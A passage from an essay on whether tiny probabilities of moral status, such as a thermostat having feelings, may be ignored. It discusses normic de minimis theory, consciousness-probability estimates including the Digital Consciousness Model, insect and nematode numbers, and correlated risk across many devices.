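An obvious fix is to group outcomes that are equally good or bad. Blue and brown asbestos do the same harm, so they count as one outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This works for the wall, but not for Pruss's game, in which every prize has a different value. It may not work for the thermostat either, since a longer pain is presumably worse than a shorter one.

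*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, suggests grouping neighbouring outcomes until each group is probable enough to count. In Pruss's game, a player could treat all the prizes between $1 million and $1.1 million as one outcome with a probability of about 5 per cent. But someone has to decide how wide the groups should be, and a wide enough group will make any risk count, even one a threshold was supposed to exclude.

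Tail discounting handles the problem better because it adds up the probabilities of everything at least as bad as a given outcome, so dividing the thermostat's pain into twenty kinds makes no difference. But it can, oddly, require the householder to count a mild harm while letting him ignore an appalling one. Suppose his house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, which he considers worse than a brief pain in a thermostat. The pain then lies somewhere in the middle of his range of outcomes rather than at the bad end, so he has to count it. He could still ignore the possibility that the thermostat suffers more terribly than anything else he might plausibly face.

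### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith thinks these difficulties come from using probability to decide what to ignore. He supports this with a "death lottery", in which someone draws a ticket from a barrel and puts an innocent person to death if the ticket is marked. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, although the drive might kill someone. They would not enter an innocent person in a death lottery to get the same painkillers, even if the barrel held so many tickets that the lottery was less likely to kill someone than the drive.

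Smith's reason is that a death on the drive would be not only rare but abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. If a twenty-minute bus ride takes an hour, something must have interfered, such as a breakdown or roadworks. Similarly, if there is a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy, the brakes must have failed or someone must have run into the road. But a poker opponent with an unusually good hand may simply have been lucky, and nothing special needs explaining. The same is true if the marked ticket is drawn, since some ticket had to come out and it could as easily have been that one.

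Smith calls this kind of risk *normic*. Each possibility has a degree of abnormality, written ab, which is zero for the most normal possibilities and rises with the amount of explanation a possibility would need. A decision-maker may ignore any outcome whose abnormality is above a threshold and weigh the rest by their ordinary probabilities. Smith also allows her to include the abnormal outcomes and maximise standard expected utility.

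The important rule concerns a possibility that could come about in either of two ways:

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

If finding blue asbestos has an abnormality of 3 and finding brown has an abnormality of 5, finding one or the other has an abnormality of 3. Dividing an outcome into more specific ones gives each a smaller probability, but at least one of them is always as normal as the whole. If a risk is too normal to ignore, dividing it therefore cannot make all of its parts ignorable. The rule also deals with the death lottery, because it is perfectly normal for some ticket to be drawn and all the tickets are equally normal, so each has an abnormality of zero however many there are.

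Smith admits that the same rule causes trouble when risks accumulate. Suppose that after an earthquake, twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. If each support has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the roof has about an 18 per cent chance of falling. But a collapse is no more abnormal than the failure of one support, so if a tenant may ignore the risk of a single failure, she may also ignore the risk of collapse. Smith leaves this problem open. It seems at least as serious as the problem of the villages, because the rule would let one person ignore a risk of nearly one in five in a single building.

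### The dispute over abnormality

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, raise three objections. The first uses the playground example but replaces the rare condition with an abnormal one. An analyst who ignores abnormal possibilities must again treat the two paints as equally good. Smith's tie-break works better against this objection than against Kosonen's, because Smith removes the same states of the world for every option. An option that does worse in some state and better in none can then at best tie with its rival, and the tie-break favours the rival.

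They also object that Smith's theory would let people ignore abnormal risks that are cheap to avoid. Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid, for example, are abnormal conditions that can kill if untreated, and both have fairly cheap treatments. Some abnormal conditions may even be common, in which case the theory would let someone ignore a harm that was quite likely.

Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a patient has a fever and a rash but not Lyme disease, her symptoms need some other explanation, so the disease may no longer be abnormal enough to ignore. But he thinks a person with no symptoms or known tick bite may reasonably ignore the chance that she has early Lyme disease when planning a trip abroad.

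This is convincing for the trip, where taking the possibility seriously might mean cancelling a holiday, but less convincing when a precaution costs almost nothing. If a penny would protect the traveller against Lyme disease, Smith's theory would still permit her to ignore the disease and keep the penny. The tie-break would not help, because the options already differ by a penny.

Their remaining objection is that the worst dangers are sometimes the most abnormal. Radon is normal in some regions, but an extremely high level would be abnormal even there, and far more dangerous than the usual level. Smith replies that a high level doesn't call for explanation just because we know the average. It would if someone had thoroughly tested the building materials and found them safe.

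Smith accepts that his theory allows people to ignore some extremely severe possibilities, and he thinks this is correct. He borrows an example in which a shopper chooses between two grocery shops. The road to the closer, cheaper shop passes some diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance that she will hit an envoy's car, prevent a peace deal and start a nuclear war. If she counted this risk, it could outweigh the shorter distance and lower prices. Smith thinks she should be free to choose that shop anyway.

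Even supporters of the normic account do not think that abnormality can replace probability altogether. *Three conceptions of risk*, a paper critical of the account, quotes Smith and two co-authors admitting that it cannot provide everything we need from a notion of risk.

### Would a feeling thermostat be abnormal?

Smith does not discuss moral status, but his theory would allow the householder to ignore the thermostat's feelings if their existence would require a special explanation. At first sight it would, because an engineer can explain everything the device does by describing a sensor, a switch and some wiring. If it turned out to feel cold, most people would want to know how that was possible.

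However, the abnormal events in Smith's examples all involve something going wrong, such as failed brakes or a blocked road. Nothing would have gone wrong in a thermostat that had feelings. If thermostats of that design have experiences, they have them whenever they are working normally, and a unit that felt nothing would be the exception. If we discovered that they have experiences, we would be surprised by the laws of nature, or by which theory of consciousness is true, rather than by an abnormal event.

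The answer may then depend on which theory of consciousness the householder finds natural. If he thinks consciousness requires a brain, a thermostat with feelings would need a lot of explanation. If he thinks processing information is enough, the thermostat's feelings would have the same explanation as his own, and he would be puzzled if it had no feelings. Someone undecided between the two theories has no clear reason to call either the thermostat's feelings or their absence abnormal.

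The rarity of feelings would not justify ignoring the possibility that a thermostat has them. Even if we knew that only one in a million kinds of object had feelings, finding that thermostats were among them might be like drawing the marked ticket in a lottery, which is improbable but not abnormal. Smith says the same about radon, where average levels alone do not justify ignoring the possibility of a high one. Something like a test that the thermostat had passed would justify ignoring the possibility, but nobody has a test for feelings in thermostats.

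The householder's best case for ignoring the thermostat's possible feelings is that, in every animal people confidently believe to have feelings, those feelings seem to depend on a nervous system, and the thermostat has nothing like one. If he takes this as evidence about how feelings arise, rather than a statistic about where they occur, he can reasonably say that a feeling thermostat would need a special explanation. A panpsychist will reply that people recognise feelings only in creatures that resemble themselves, so the pattern reflects where they have looked.

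## How low is the probability for an ordinary device?

No instrument can detect feelings in a thermostat, so a householder who wants a probability has to build it from theories of consciousness. For each theory he needs his credence that the theory is true and the chance that the thermostat would be conscious if it were. He multiplies these two numbers and adds up the results:

P(conscious) = sum over all theories of P(theory) × P(conscious if the theory is true)

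The theories have to exclude one another, and their credences have to sum to 1. The figures in this table are only illustrations.

| Theory | Credence in the theory | Chance that a thermostat is conscious if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness requires life | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Consciousness requires complex processing, such as monitoring one's own states | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
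| Consciousness is integrated information | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Information has an experiential side | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| All matter has some experience (panpsychism) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | about 0.02 |

Nearly all of the 0.02 comes from the last three theories, to which the householder gives only a tenth of his credence in total. If he dropped them and divided their credence between the other two, his estimate would fall by a factor of more than 400. His estimate therefore depends mostly on how much credence he gives to theories he thinks are probably false.

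The householder has some reason not to dismiss panpsychism or integrated information theory. According to *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch places both in a "zone of reasonable disagreement". That makes a credence of zero in either hard to justify, though it doesn't determine what the householder's credence should be.

### Thermostats as information processors

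Chalmers took the idea of a conscious thermostat seriously in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* recounts that he imagined a scale running from fish down through slugs and neural networks to thermostats, and asked where on it consciousness should "wink out". He thought that consciousness in thermostats was "one reasonable way for things to go", although a thermostat would not be intelligent or think.

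The idea fits the hypothesis, quoted in *Chalmers Again* (2019), that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. When someone looks at a row of colours, the differences among the colours she experiences correspond to differences among the states of her visual system. Chalmers suggests that the same pattern of information is present in both. A thermostat has a far simpler pattern, with one state for "too cold" and one for "warm enough". If that pattern also had an experiential aspect, the thermostat's experience would presumably have just two states. The hypothesis does not imply that either would feel like being cold, or would be unpleasant.

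In *What is it Like to be a Thermostat?*, Chalmers finds that thermostats process information in similar ways to connectionist networks, which consist of many simple connected units. Someone who thinks such a network is conscious because of how it processes information has to say what the thermostat lacks. Chalmers argues that complexity isn't a sufficient answer, because it can't explain awareness alone.

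This is a good challenge to anyone who is certain that thermostats feel nothing, but a weaker reason to think that they do feel something. Consciousness might disappear somewhere between slugs and thermostats even if nobody can say where, just as it is dark at midnight even though nobody can say exactly when dusk becomes night. Chalmers also allows that perhaps only some information has an experiential aspect. The householder can accept the hypothesis and still doubt that a thermostat has the right kind of information, which is why the table gives a chance of 0.5 rather than 1.

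According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a system's causal powers go beyond those of its separate parts. A critical essay, *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, calls the theory a radical form of panpsychism because it assigns some degree of consciousness to virtually anything, including a thermostat. The same would apply to a photodiode, which can respond to light and dark as a thermostat responds to warm and cold.

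But the answer for a particular device may depend on how its parts affect one another. In a basic thermostat, the sensor operates the switch, while the switch affects the sensor only by warming the room. An engineer can explain nearly everything the device does by describing these parts one at a time, which suggests little or no integration. A thermostat that did the same job with parts that constantly influenced one another would be a better candidate for moral status. The householder's 0.25 reflects his doubts about both the wiring and how to apply the theory.

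### Why conscious particles don't make a conscious thermostat

Even if panpsychism is true, a thermostat might not be conscious. Every particle in it could have some trace of experience without the thermostat as a whole having any. Similarly, everyone in a football crowd has experiences, but hardly anyone thinks the crowd itself is a further subject with its own experiences.

The combination problem is the difficulty of explaining how small experiences could add up to a larger one. *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* lists it among the challenges for panpsychism. Panpsychists need a solution because they need the particles in a human brain to form a subject, and their solution for brains will also determine what they should say about thermostats. If particles form a subject when they are sufficiently integrated, the householder must again ask how integrated his thermostat is. If they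 form one only in living things, the thermostat is no more likely to be conscious than it would be on a biological theory. The table's 0.1 is the chance that thermostats form subjects under the correct rule for combining experiences.

A panpsychist who worries about the particles themselves has no special reason to worry about thermostats. Unplugging a thermostat doesn't destroy its particles, and an equal weight of the same materials in a landfill contains just as many.

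### Tomasik's case for laptops

Most people assume that laptops and phones feel nothing. The survey *The State of AI Consciousness Research* explains subjective experience by contrasting the reader with the device she is reading on, since there is presumably nothing it is like to be the device. Brian Tomasik (2014), a writer concerned with reducing suffering, disagrees. He points out that laptops and smartphones resemble the architecture of a brain in several ways and combine many components of a cognitive system to perform many functions.

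*Why Your Laptop May Be Marginally Sentient* argues that an operating system from 1995 is closer to a brain than an image classifier from 2015 considered by itself, because it has more of the components that make minds run, even though the classifier may use more advanced methods. The paper concludes that laptops "deserve to be called marginally sentient". By this standard, a basic thermostat is much less like a brain than a laptop is, because it makes one measurement and operates one switch. A "smart" thermostat, with a processor, memory and a network connection, would be closer.

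Tomasik (2014) presents the more general view behind this in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*. He asks why people who don't understand their own consciousness are so sure that extremely simple minds have none, and he proposes treating consciousness as intrinsic to computation. Because he regards all physical processes as computations, he accepts that this is a kind of panpsychism.

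His question is hard to answer for someone who claims to be certain that a laptop isn't conscious. But someone who can't rule it out may still think it extremely unlikely, and the parallels between laptops and brains aren't enough to determine how unlikely. A laptop has memory and passes messages between its parts, but so does a busy office. Theories of consciousness differ on which parallels matter, so the householder still has to decide how much credence to give each theory.

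"Marginally sentient" describes an amount of sentience, whereas de minimis principles usually concern a probability. Suppose one person is 90 per cent sure that her laptop has a minute amount of feeling, while her neighbour thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that his laptop feels as much as a mouse. Both may give their laptops almost no weight. But if the threshold is 1 in 10,000, only the neighbour can dismiss the possibility as too improbable. The first person would have to argue that the harm is too slight to matter, even though she thinks it is very likely to be real.

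### The case for a probability near zero

*Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* defends the view that consciousness is an adaptation for dealing with the problems of living. On this view, feelings exist because an animal that feels hunger or pain is presumably more likely to eat and avoid injury. A thermostat has no such problems, since it regulates a room's temperature for the people in it and will last just as long if the room is cold. The view rules out consciousness in most, but not all, non-living things.

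Theories that allow non-living things to be conscious usually require far more than a thermostat has. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort the major theories into five levels, according to whether they focus on behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the regulation of an organism or its interaction with its surroundings. They list 37 indicators of consciousness across these levels, such as a model of oneself and a body at risk of ceasing to exist. Even "with considerable charity", they credit a thermostat with only two: responses that vary appropriately with circumstances and a sort of homeostatic regulation.

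Chandaria and colleagues then estimate the probability of consciousness at each level and average the results, weighting each level by how likely they think it is to be the one that matters. With equal weights, the thermostat's probability is 0.000. It is still 0.000 when they put 80 per cent of the weight on behaviour and computation, or on organisms and their surroundings. Across the same two weightings, an optimistic assessment of current language models ranges from 0.793 to 0.099. So there is serious disagreement about language models, but none of these weightings makes a thermostat a plausible candidate for consciousness.

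However, Chandaria and colleagues made up the inputs to illustrate the method, and a result of 0.000 could be any probability below 0.0005, which is 500 times as high as one in a million. They also set aside the question of what consciousness ultimately is, so panpsychism has no level of its own. Integrated information theory does have one, but its indicators include a self-model and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Someone who thinks the theory covers thermostats would not require either.

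The case for a low probability is therefore strong, but it doesn't easily yield an extremely low one. Suppose the householder wants his total to be below one in a million. If he thinks a thermostat has a 0.25 chance of being conscious on integrated information theory, his credence in that theory has to be below 4 in a million. Few people could defend being that confident that a theory some scientists accept is false. He could argue instead that his thermostat has no integration even on that theory, but he would then have to be almost equally sure that he understands both the theory and the thermostat's wiring correctly.

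### The Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, made a much more detailed attempt at this kind of estimate. Their model contains 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, and others are looser views, such as that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Each stance connects consciousness with some of 20 general features, such as attention or intelligence. The researchers judge whether a system has these features from 206 more specific indicators, such as being carbon-based, which is an indicator of biological similarity.

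Every system starts with a 1 in 6 probability of being conscious, before any evidence is considered. The researchers asked experts how likely the system was to have each indicator, or answered themselves where they thought the answer was uncontroversial. For each stance, the model then raises or lowers the starting probability according to how much more common the indicators and features would be in conscious systems than in others. The researchers then averaged the results, weighting each stance by how plausible 13 experts found it.

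They applied the model to humans, chickens, 2024 language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and replying from a fixed script.

| System | Source of the answers about indicators | Range of results across stances | Weighted result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | The researchers | at most 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
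| 2024 language models | 16 experts, 10 of whom answered only some questions | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Chickens | 2 experts | 0.2 to 0.82 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| Humans | The researchers | 0.6 to 0.96 | 0.85 | 28 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the system is conscious than if it is not. A ratio above 1 favours consciousness and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A starting probability of 1 in 6 means odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. For language models, multiplying 0.2 by 0.43 gives odds of about 0.086, which is a probability of 0.08. (ELIZA's ratio of 0.05 seems to come from rounding its result up to 0.01. The unrounded 0.006 implies a ratio of about 0.03.)

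A probability of only 0.85 for humans looks absurd because the model leaves out what people know about their own experiences. It treats humans as an unfamiliar species known only by the indicators. Starting from a probability of 0.5 instead of 1 in 6 raises the result for humans to 0.95. Shiller and colleagues admit that 1 in 6 is largely arbitrary, and say they chose it partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. They warn against concluding that language models have an 8 per cent chance of being conscious. They are more confident about the order of the systems and about whether the evidence counts for or against each one, since neither changed much when they tried other starting probabilities.

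The systems assessed did not include a thermostat, so ELIZA is the nearest substitute. The evidence against ELIZA divides its odds of being conscious by about 33. To get from a starting probability of 1 in 6 to one in a million, the householder would have to divide the odds by about 200,000, which would take far stronger evidence. If he started at one in a million instead, evidence as strong as that against ELIZA would take him to about 1 in 33 million, but that figure would be so low mostly because of his starting point.

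Even the factor of 33 is uncertain. The model treats indicators as independent, although many are probably correlated, so it may count the same evidence more than once. When Shiller and colleagues used fewer categories for strength of evidence, the results for ELIZA and humans moved in the same directions but by much less.

The stances also give little or no weight to the theories on which a thermostat is most likely to be conscious. There is no panpsychist stance, although the researchers list panpsychism among those they might add. Integrated information theory is included, but the experts gave it an average plausibility of only 1.9 out of 10, with individual ratings from 0 to 8. It therefore has about 3 per cent of the total weight, close to the householder's 4 per cent. The model's result for ELIZA is thus only a rough guide to how likely a thermostat is to be conscious on these theories.

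### Three probabilities for one thermostat

If a householder settles on 0.02, the chance that unplugging his thermostat hurts it is lower than that, because the thermostat would also need experiences that feel good or bad, and unplugging it would have to affect them. The figures below are again only illustrations, and each probability in the middle column assumes a yes to every earlier question.

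| Question | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Is the thermostat conscious? | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Do its experiences have valence? | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Does our treatment affect how good or bad they are? | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The second probability is low because the theories that account for nearly all of the 0.02 don't connect experience with valence, meaning feeling good or bad. Chalmers thinks that good and bad feelings are among the most primitive kinds of consciousness in evolution, so if insects are conscious, they very plausibly feel pain. He finds the connection much less clear in AI systems, and there is even less reason to expect it in a thermostat. But on one of the Digital Consciousness Model's stances, valence is itself the sign of consciousness. If a thermostat were conscious for that reason, the second probability would be close to 1. The householder should therefore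 estimate the probability of valence separately for each theory.

The third probability is low because nobody knows what would be good or bad for a thermostat. Some thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it cools, even when the power is off. If the bending were the source of the experience, unplugging the device might make no difference.

Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the householder can ignore the 1 in 100,000 chance that unplugging the thermostat affects it for better or worse, but not the 1 in 1,000 chance that it is sentient or the 1 in 50 chance that it is conscious. With a threshold of one in a million, he can't ignore any of them. He has to decide which of the three probabilities the threshold is meant for before he compares a number with it.

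The probability of moral status depends on whether experience without valence is enough for it. Chalmers discusses a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. Declan Smithies, the philosopher who proposed the example, judges that the blob clearly lacks moral status because nobody can make its life go better or worse. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to give it partial moral status but isn't sure. If the householder finds the two views equally likely, he should add half of the remaining 0.019 to the 0.001 probability of sentience, which gives 0.0105, more than ten times the probability of sentience alone.

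The figure of 0.00001 applies to a single act, but the householder will do many things to his thermostat over the years, and eventually someone will probably crush it for scrap. Suppose that, if the thermostat is sentient, the chance that at least one of these acts would affect its feelings is 0.3. Multiplying this by the probability that the thermostat is sentient gives 0.0003, which is above Buffon's threshold, even though each act taken separately might fall below it.

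Multiplying also compounds errors. If each of the three probabilities could be three times too high or too low, their product could be 27 times too high or too low. The true figure might then be anywhere from about 1 in 2.7 million to about 1 in 3,700, a range that includes both thresholds he tried.

### Can anyone have a credence this small?

Estimating the probability for a thermostat can expose commitments a householder hadn't noticed, such as the near-certainty about integrated information theory that he would need to get below one in a million. But a figure like 0.00001 looks like false precision when experts can't agree even about sophisticated AI systems. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reviews the leading theories and the best-known arguments about conscious AI, finds that none of them settles much, and calls the result "a morass of uncertainty".

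Very small figures face a more specific objection, which is that the reasoning behind them could be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this point about scientific estimates of very improbable disasters. When an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may matter more than the number it yields. For the thermostat, this sets a floor:

P(conscious) ≥ P(the reasoning is wrong) × P(conscious if the reasoning is wrong)

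This is why the householder who was 99 per cent confident in a theory on which the thermostat had a one-in-a-billion chance of moral status still had a credence of about 1 in 100,000. To get much lower, he would have to be more confident in the theory, and even 99 per cent confidence in a philosophical theory is rarely justified.

But the floor isn't the same for everyone. If the theory is wrong, the householder should go back to the probability he would have given without it, which may be lower than 1 in 1,000. If it is one in a billion, the floor is only 1 in 100 billion. He can't use the theory to defend that starting point, since he is now assuming the theory is wrong, but he might think that an arbitrary object is very unlikely to be conscious unless there is some reason to think it is. He could also be wrong about spoons and clouds, so the possibility of error gives him a reason to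 avoid extreme confidence in general, without supporting the view that thermostats are more likely than spoons to have feelings.

Theories nobody has thought of yet have a similar effect. In his table, the householder divides all his credence among known theories, as the Digital Consciousness Model does. Shiller and colleagues considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" but decided against it because they didn't know how probable to make it or what it would imply about any system. Suppose the householder gives such a theory a credence of 0.05 and a 0.01 chance of including thermostats. That adds only 0.0005 to his estimate of about 0.02. But if he had rejected the three theories most favourable to the thermostat and reached about 0.00004, the unknown theory would raise his estimate more than tenfold.

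A low credence also requires evidence that the thermostat lacks feelings, not just a lack of evidence that it has them. If a dog doesn't react to a fall, that is some evidence that it wasn't hurt. But a thermostat's lack of reaction is equally likely whether or not it has feelings, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the householder's credence should stay where it was. Chandaria and colleagues similarly warn against treating the lack of a positive result as evidence of absence when an indicator doesn't apply to a system.

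Their result for the thermostat may depend partly on that mistake. They count 35 of the 37 indicators as absent, including some, such as passing a conversational test, that a thermostat couldn't display even if it were conscious. Their online tool also uses a single set of figures, calibrated to humans, for how much evidence each indicator provides. On some theories, the absence of other indicators is evidence against consciousness. For example, an engineer can open the thermostat and confirm that it contains no model of itself. That is strong evidence against consciousness if consciousness requires such a model, but little or none if consciousness is integrated information or a feature of all matter. Those two possibilities account for three-quarters of the householder's 0.02.

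## What changes when there are very many of them

The expected harm to a single thermostat is usually too small to be worth considering. The expected harm to billions of thermostats may not be, nor may the expected harm to insects, which outnumber people by more than a hundred million to one. *The Moral Importance of Invertebrates Such as Insects* (Knutsson, 2015) quotes in full an argument by the philosopher Oscar Horta based on the number of insects.

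Horta supposes that there is a 0.01 chance that insects are sentient, a figure he considers extremely conservative. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Multiplying the lower number by 0.01 gives 10¹⁶, so he concludes that we should be as concerned for insects as for 10¹⁶ animals that we knew could suffer. Even if a mammal's wellbeing counts 10,000 times as much as an insect's, insects count as much as 10¹² mammals, or about 125 for every person alive.

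The estimate of 10¹⁸ dates from 1964, and Knutsson notes that it may include springtails, tiny soil animals that zoologists no longer classify as insects. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, insects would count as much as a billion mammals. People's choices also affect these animals in large numbers. Making one silk sari takes roughly 10,000 silkworms, and *The ant you can save*, an essay on how to treat beings that may be sentient, says that humans kill quadrillions of invertebrates a year.

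A chance of 0.01 is well above the thresholds that philosophers usually propose, so someone using those thresholds could not ignore Horta's insects. His method also gives large totals for much smaller chances. If the chance were one in a billion, insects would count as much as a billion animals that we knew could suffer, but someone who ignored probabilities below one in a million would not count them at all. Knutsson thinks that a de minimis principle must therefore depend on both the probability and how much is at stake.

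*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) does a similar calculation for AI, multiplying the probability that a type of AI system is conscious by the number of such systems and by how much they might suffer. It notes that cheap copying could create billions of them.

### The rebugnant conclusion

Parfit's original "repugnant conclusion" is that, for any number of people with excellent lives, some much larger human population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives were barely worth living (quoted in Zuber, Venkatesh and Tännsjö, 2021, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*).

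In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) explains how someone might come to accept this. Suppose we can create either one million people with a million units of pleasure each, or two million people with 999,999 units each. Many people would choose the second population, because it has nearly twice as much pleasure in total and everyone in it is almost as happy. They might then prefer four million people with 999,998 units each, and so on, until everyone has a single unit. Each step nearly doubles the total until the last few, and the final step leaves it unchanged.

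Sebo's version replaces the enormous human population with insects. Other things equal, a utilitarian who wants to maximise total pleasure should create a population of ants rather than one of humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total. He calls this the *rebugnant conclusion*. For example, if a person has a million times as much pleasure as an ant, eight billion people have as much as 8 × 10¹⁵ ants. A conservative estimate of the number of ants alive today is between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶.

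A threshold for small probabilities does not block this conclusion, which would follow even if we were certain that ants were sentient. The threshold matters more in a related problem that Sebo calls "Pascal's bugging", after Pascal's Mugging. In Pascal's bugging, a vast number of beings certainly exist, but there is only a minute chance that they feel anything. Sebo thinks the real test for utilitarians is a being with around a one in 100 million chance of sentience, rather than one in ten. With enough such beings, expected value can still favour them over humans.

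Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory but may be able to avoid some of them in practice. People know little about how to make insects' lives better, or even whether those lives are good or bad overall. Helping humanity survive might also do more for future beings of every kind than helping insects now. But if these are the only reasons to put humans first, the case for doing so could weaken as people learn more. Even very little power to help microbes could matter, since small effects on each microbe could add up.

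Sebo adds that the problem extends beyond utilitarianism, because any theory with a duty to help others or avoid harming them has to compare small populations of large animals with large populations of small ones. In *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022), he argues more generally that people should give at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that some such principles may lead to the "radical deprioritization" of humanity.

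### Nematodes, mites and springtails

People who fund and study animal charities are now having a version of this argument about soil animals. Almost any change in what people eat changes how much land is used for crops or pasture, and therefore how many nematodes, mites and springtails live in it. Some funders and researchers put the probability that a nematode is sentient at several per cent or more, and conclude that the effects on soil animals outweigh the benefits to the chickens, cows or people a charity means to help. Their critics think the probability is so close to zero that acting on it would be like giving in to Pascal's mugger. They also object to using methods for comparing welfare across species on animals with such simple nervous systems.

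A de minimis threshold may not settle this dispute, even though it would let the critics ignore nematodes if the probability were low enough. Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, argues that debates about whether to put simpler animals first should focus on how much they can feel. Someone could be certain that shrimp and insects feel pain and still think that each feels too little for their numbers to make up the difference.

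A calculation for nematodes supports Buhler. In the discussion of his post, Vasco Grilo estimates that soil nematodes together have 169 times as many neurons as all humans. At about 300 neurons each, that is some 4 × 10²⁰ nematodes. If the chance that they are sentient is only one in a million, and welfare is proportional to the number of neurons, they count as much as about 1.4 million people. If each sentient nematode can instead feel one per cent as much as a person, they count as much as roughly four trillion people, nearly 500 times the world's population. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly three million, even though the chance of sentience is the same in both.

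Derek Shiller, one of the researchers behind the Digital Consciousness Model, replies to Buhler that nobody has a good theory of how to get from neurons to welfare. He thinks a small brain is evidence that an animal feels nothing, rather than that its feelings are faint. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a sentient nematode can feel a tenth as much as a person, its expected capacity for welfare is at least one per cent of a person's. Knutsson gives another reason to suspect that small animals' pains could be strong. If pain evolved to make animals avoid harm, very weak pain might not have been enough to make them do so.

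Grilo objects that such an estimate depends too heavily on how much credence people give each theory. He imagines asking seven-year-olds how the force of gravity weakens with distance, with 60 per cent correctly choosing the square of the distance, 20 per cent the 20th power and 20 per cent the 200th. Averaging their answers gives a power of 45.2, which is absurd. The answers deserve little weight because the children have no evidence for them. The one per cent figure for nematodes has the same weakness, because nobody has much evidence for giving the theory behind it a credence of 10 per cent rather than one in a million. Shiller is right that a small brain does not show that an animal's feelings are weak, but this leaves us unsure how strong they are and gives us no figure to multiply by 4 × 10²⁰.

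### One answer for ten billion thermostats

Large numbers affect the risk from a chemical differently from the risk to thermostats. If a chemical gives each of 300 million people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, we should expect about 300 deaths, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 230 and 370. The chance that nobody dies is about one in 10¹³⁰.

Suppose there are ten billion thermostats of the same design, and a householder assigns a probability of one in a million to the claim that such devices feel something and that people's treatment harms them. The expected number harmed is 10,000, but because the thermostats share a design, the actual number would be either zero or ten billion.

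| | Chemical | Thermostats |
|---|---|---|
| Number exposed | 300 million people | 10 billion devices |
| Probability of harm to each | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected number harmed | 300 | 10,000 |
| Chance that at least one is harmed | almost 100% | 0.0001% |
| Likely result | about 300 deaths | no harm at all |

An insurer faces a similar difference between car accidents and earthquakes. If it insures a million drivers, it can predict its yearly bill fairly well, because one driver's accident hardly affects another's. If it insures a million houses in one city against earthquakes, it will probably pay nothing this year but might have to pay for nearly all of them at once. Insuring more houses in that city increases the possible loss without making an earthquake more likely.

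In an analysis for Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck assumes for simplicity that either all members of a species are sentient or none are. She does not draw the contrast with chemicals, but it follows if the same is true of thermostats of one design.

A threshold on probability is therefore easier to defend for thermostats than for the pesticide in Lundgren and Stefánsson's villages. Each village council could ignore a small risk, although somebody in the country was almost certain to die. With thermostats, the chance that anything suffers is one in a million whether we consider one house or the whole world, so ignoring them one house at a time doesn't overlook a near-certain harm. The result is different with a threshold on expected harm, because the expected number of devices harmed rises from one millionth for one house to 10,000 for the whole world. Anyone who thinks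 those 10,000 expected harms should decide the matter faces the fanaticism question again, of how much to give up for a remote chance of preventing something enormous.

However, devices may share only part of the uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that thermostats of this design can feel pain. If they can, scrapping a device has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hurting it, depending on how its parts happen to break. Each device again has a one-in-a-million chance of being hurt, and the expected number hurt is again 10,000. But if thermostats can feel pain, scrapping ten billion of them will hurt about ten million, so the chance that at least one is hurt is now one in a thousand.

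A householder with a threshold of one in 10,000 could ignore the risk to his own thermostat, but a manufacturer with the same threshold could not ignore the risk to all the devices it had sold. The manufacturer first has to work out which of the uncertainties could have different answers for different devices, so it should not multiply together every probability for a single device and compare the result with its threshold.

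### Many kinds of thing

The chance of overlooking something that matters can also grow when people ignore many different kinds of thing. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, such as thermostats, calculators and doorbells, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having moral status. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the kinds has moral status is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in 500 would therefore ignore every kind, even though there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one has moral status.

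These chances are probably not independent, however. Much of the credence that a thermostat is conscious comes from theories such as panpsychism, which, if true, would make doorbells more likely to be conscious too. If such theories group the kinds so that either every kind in a group matters or none does, the chance that at least one kind matters falls quickly.

| How the 1,000 kinds are related | Chance that at least one kind matters |
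|---|---|
| All independent | 63% |
| 100 independent groups of 10 kinds | 9.5% |
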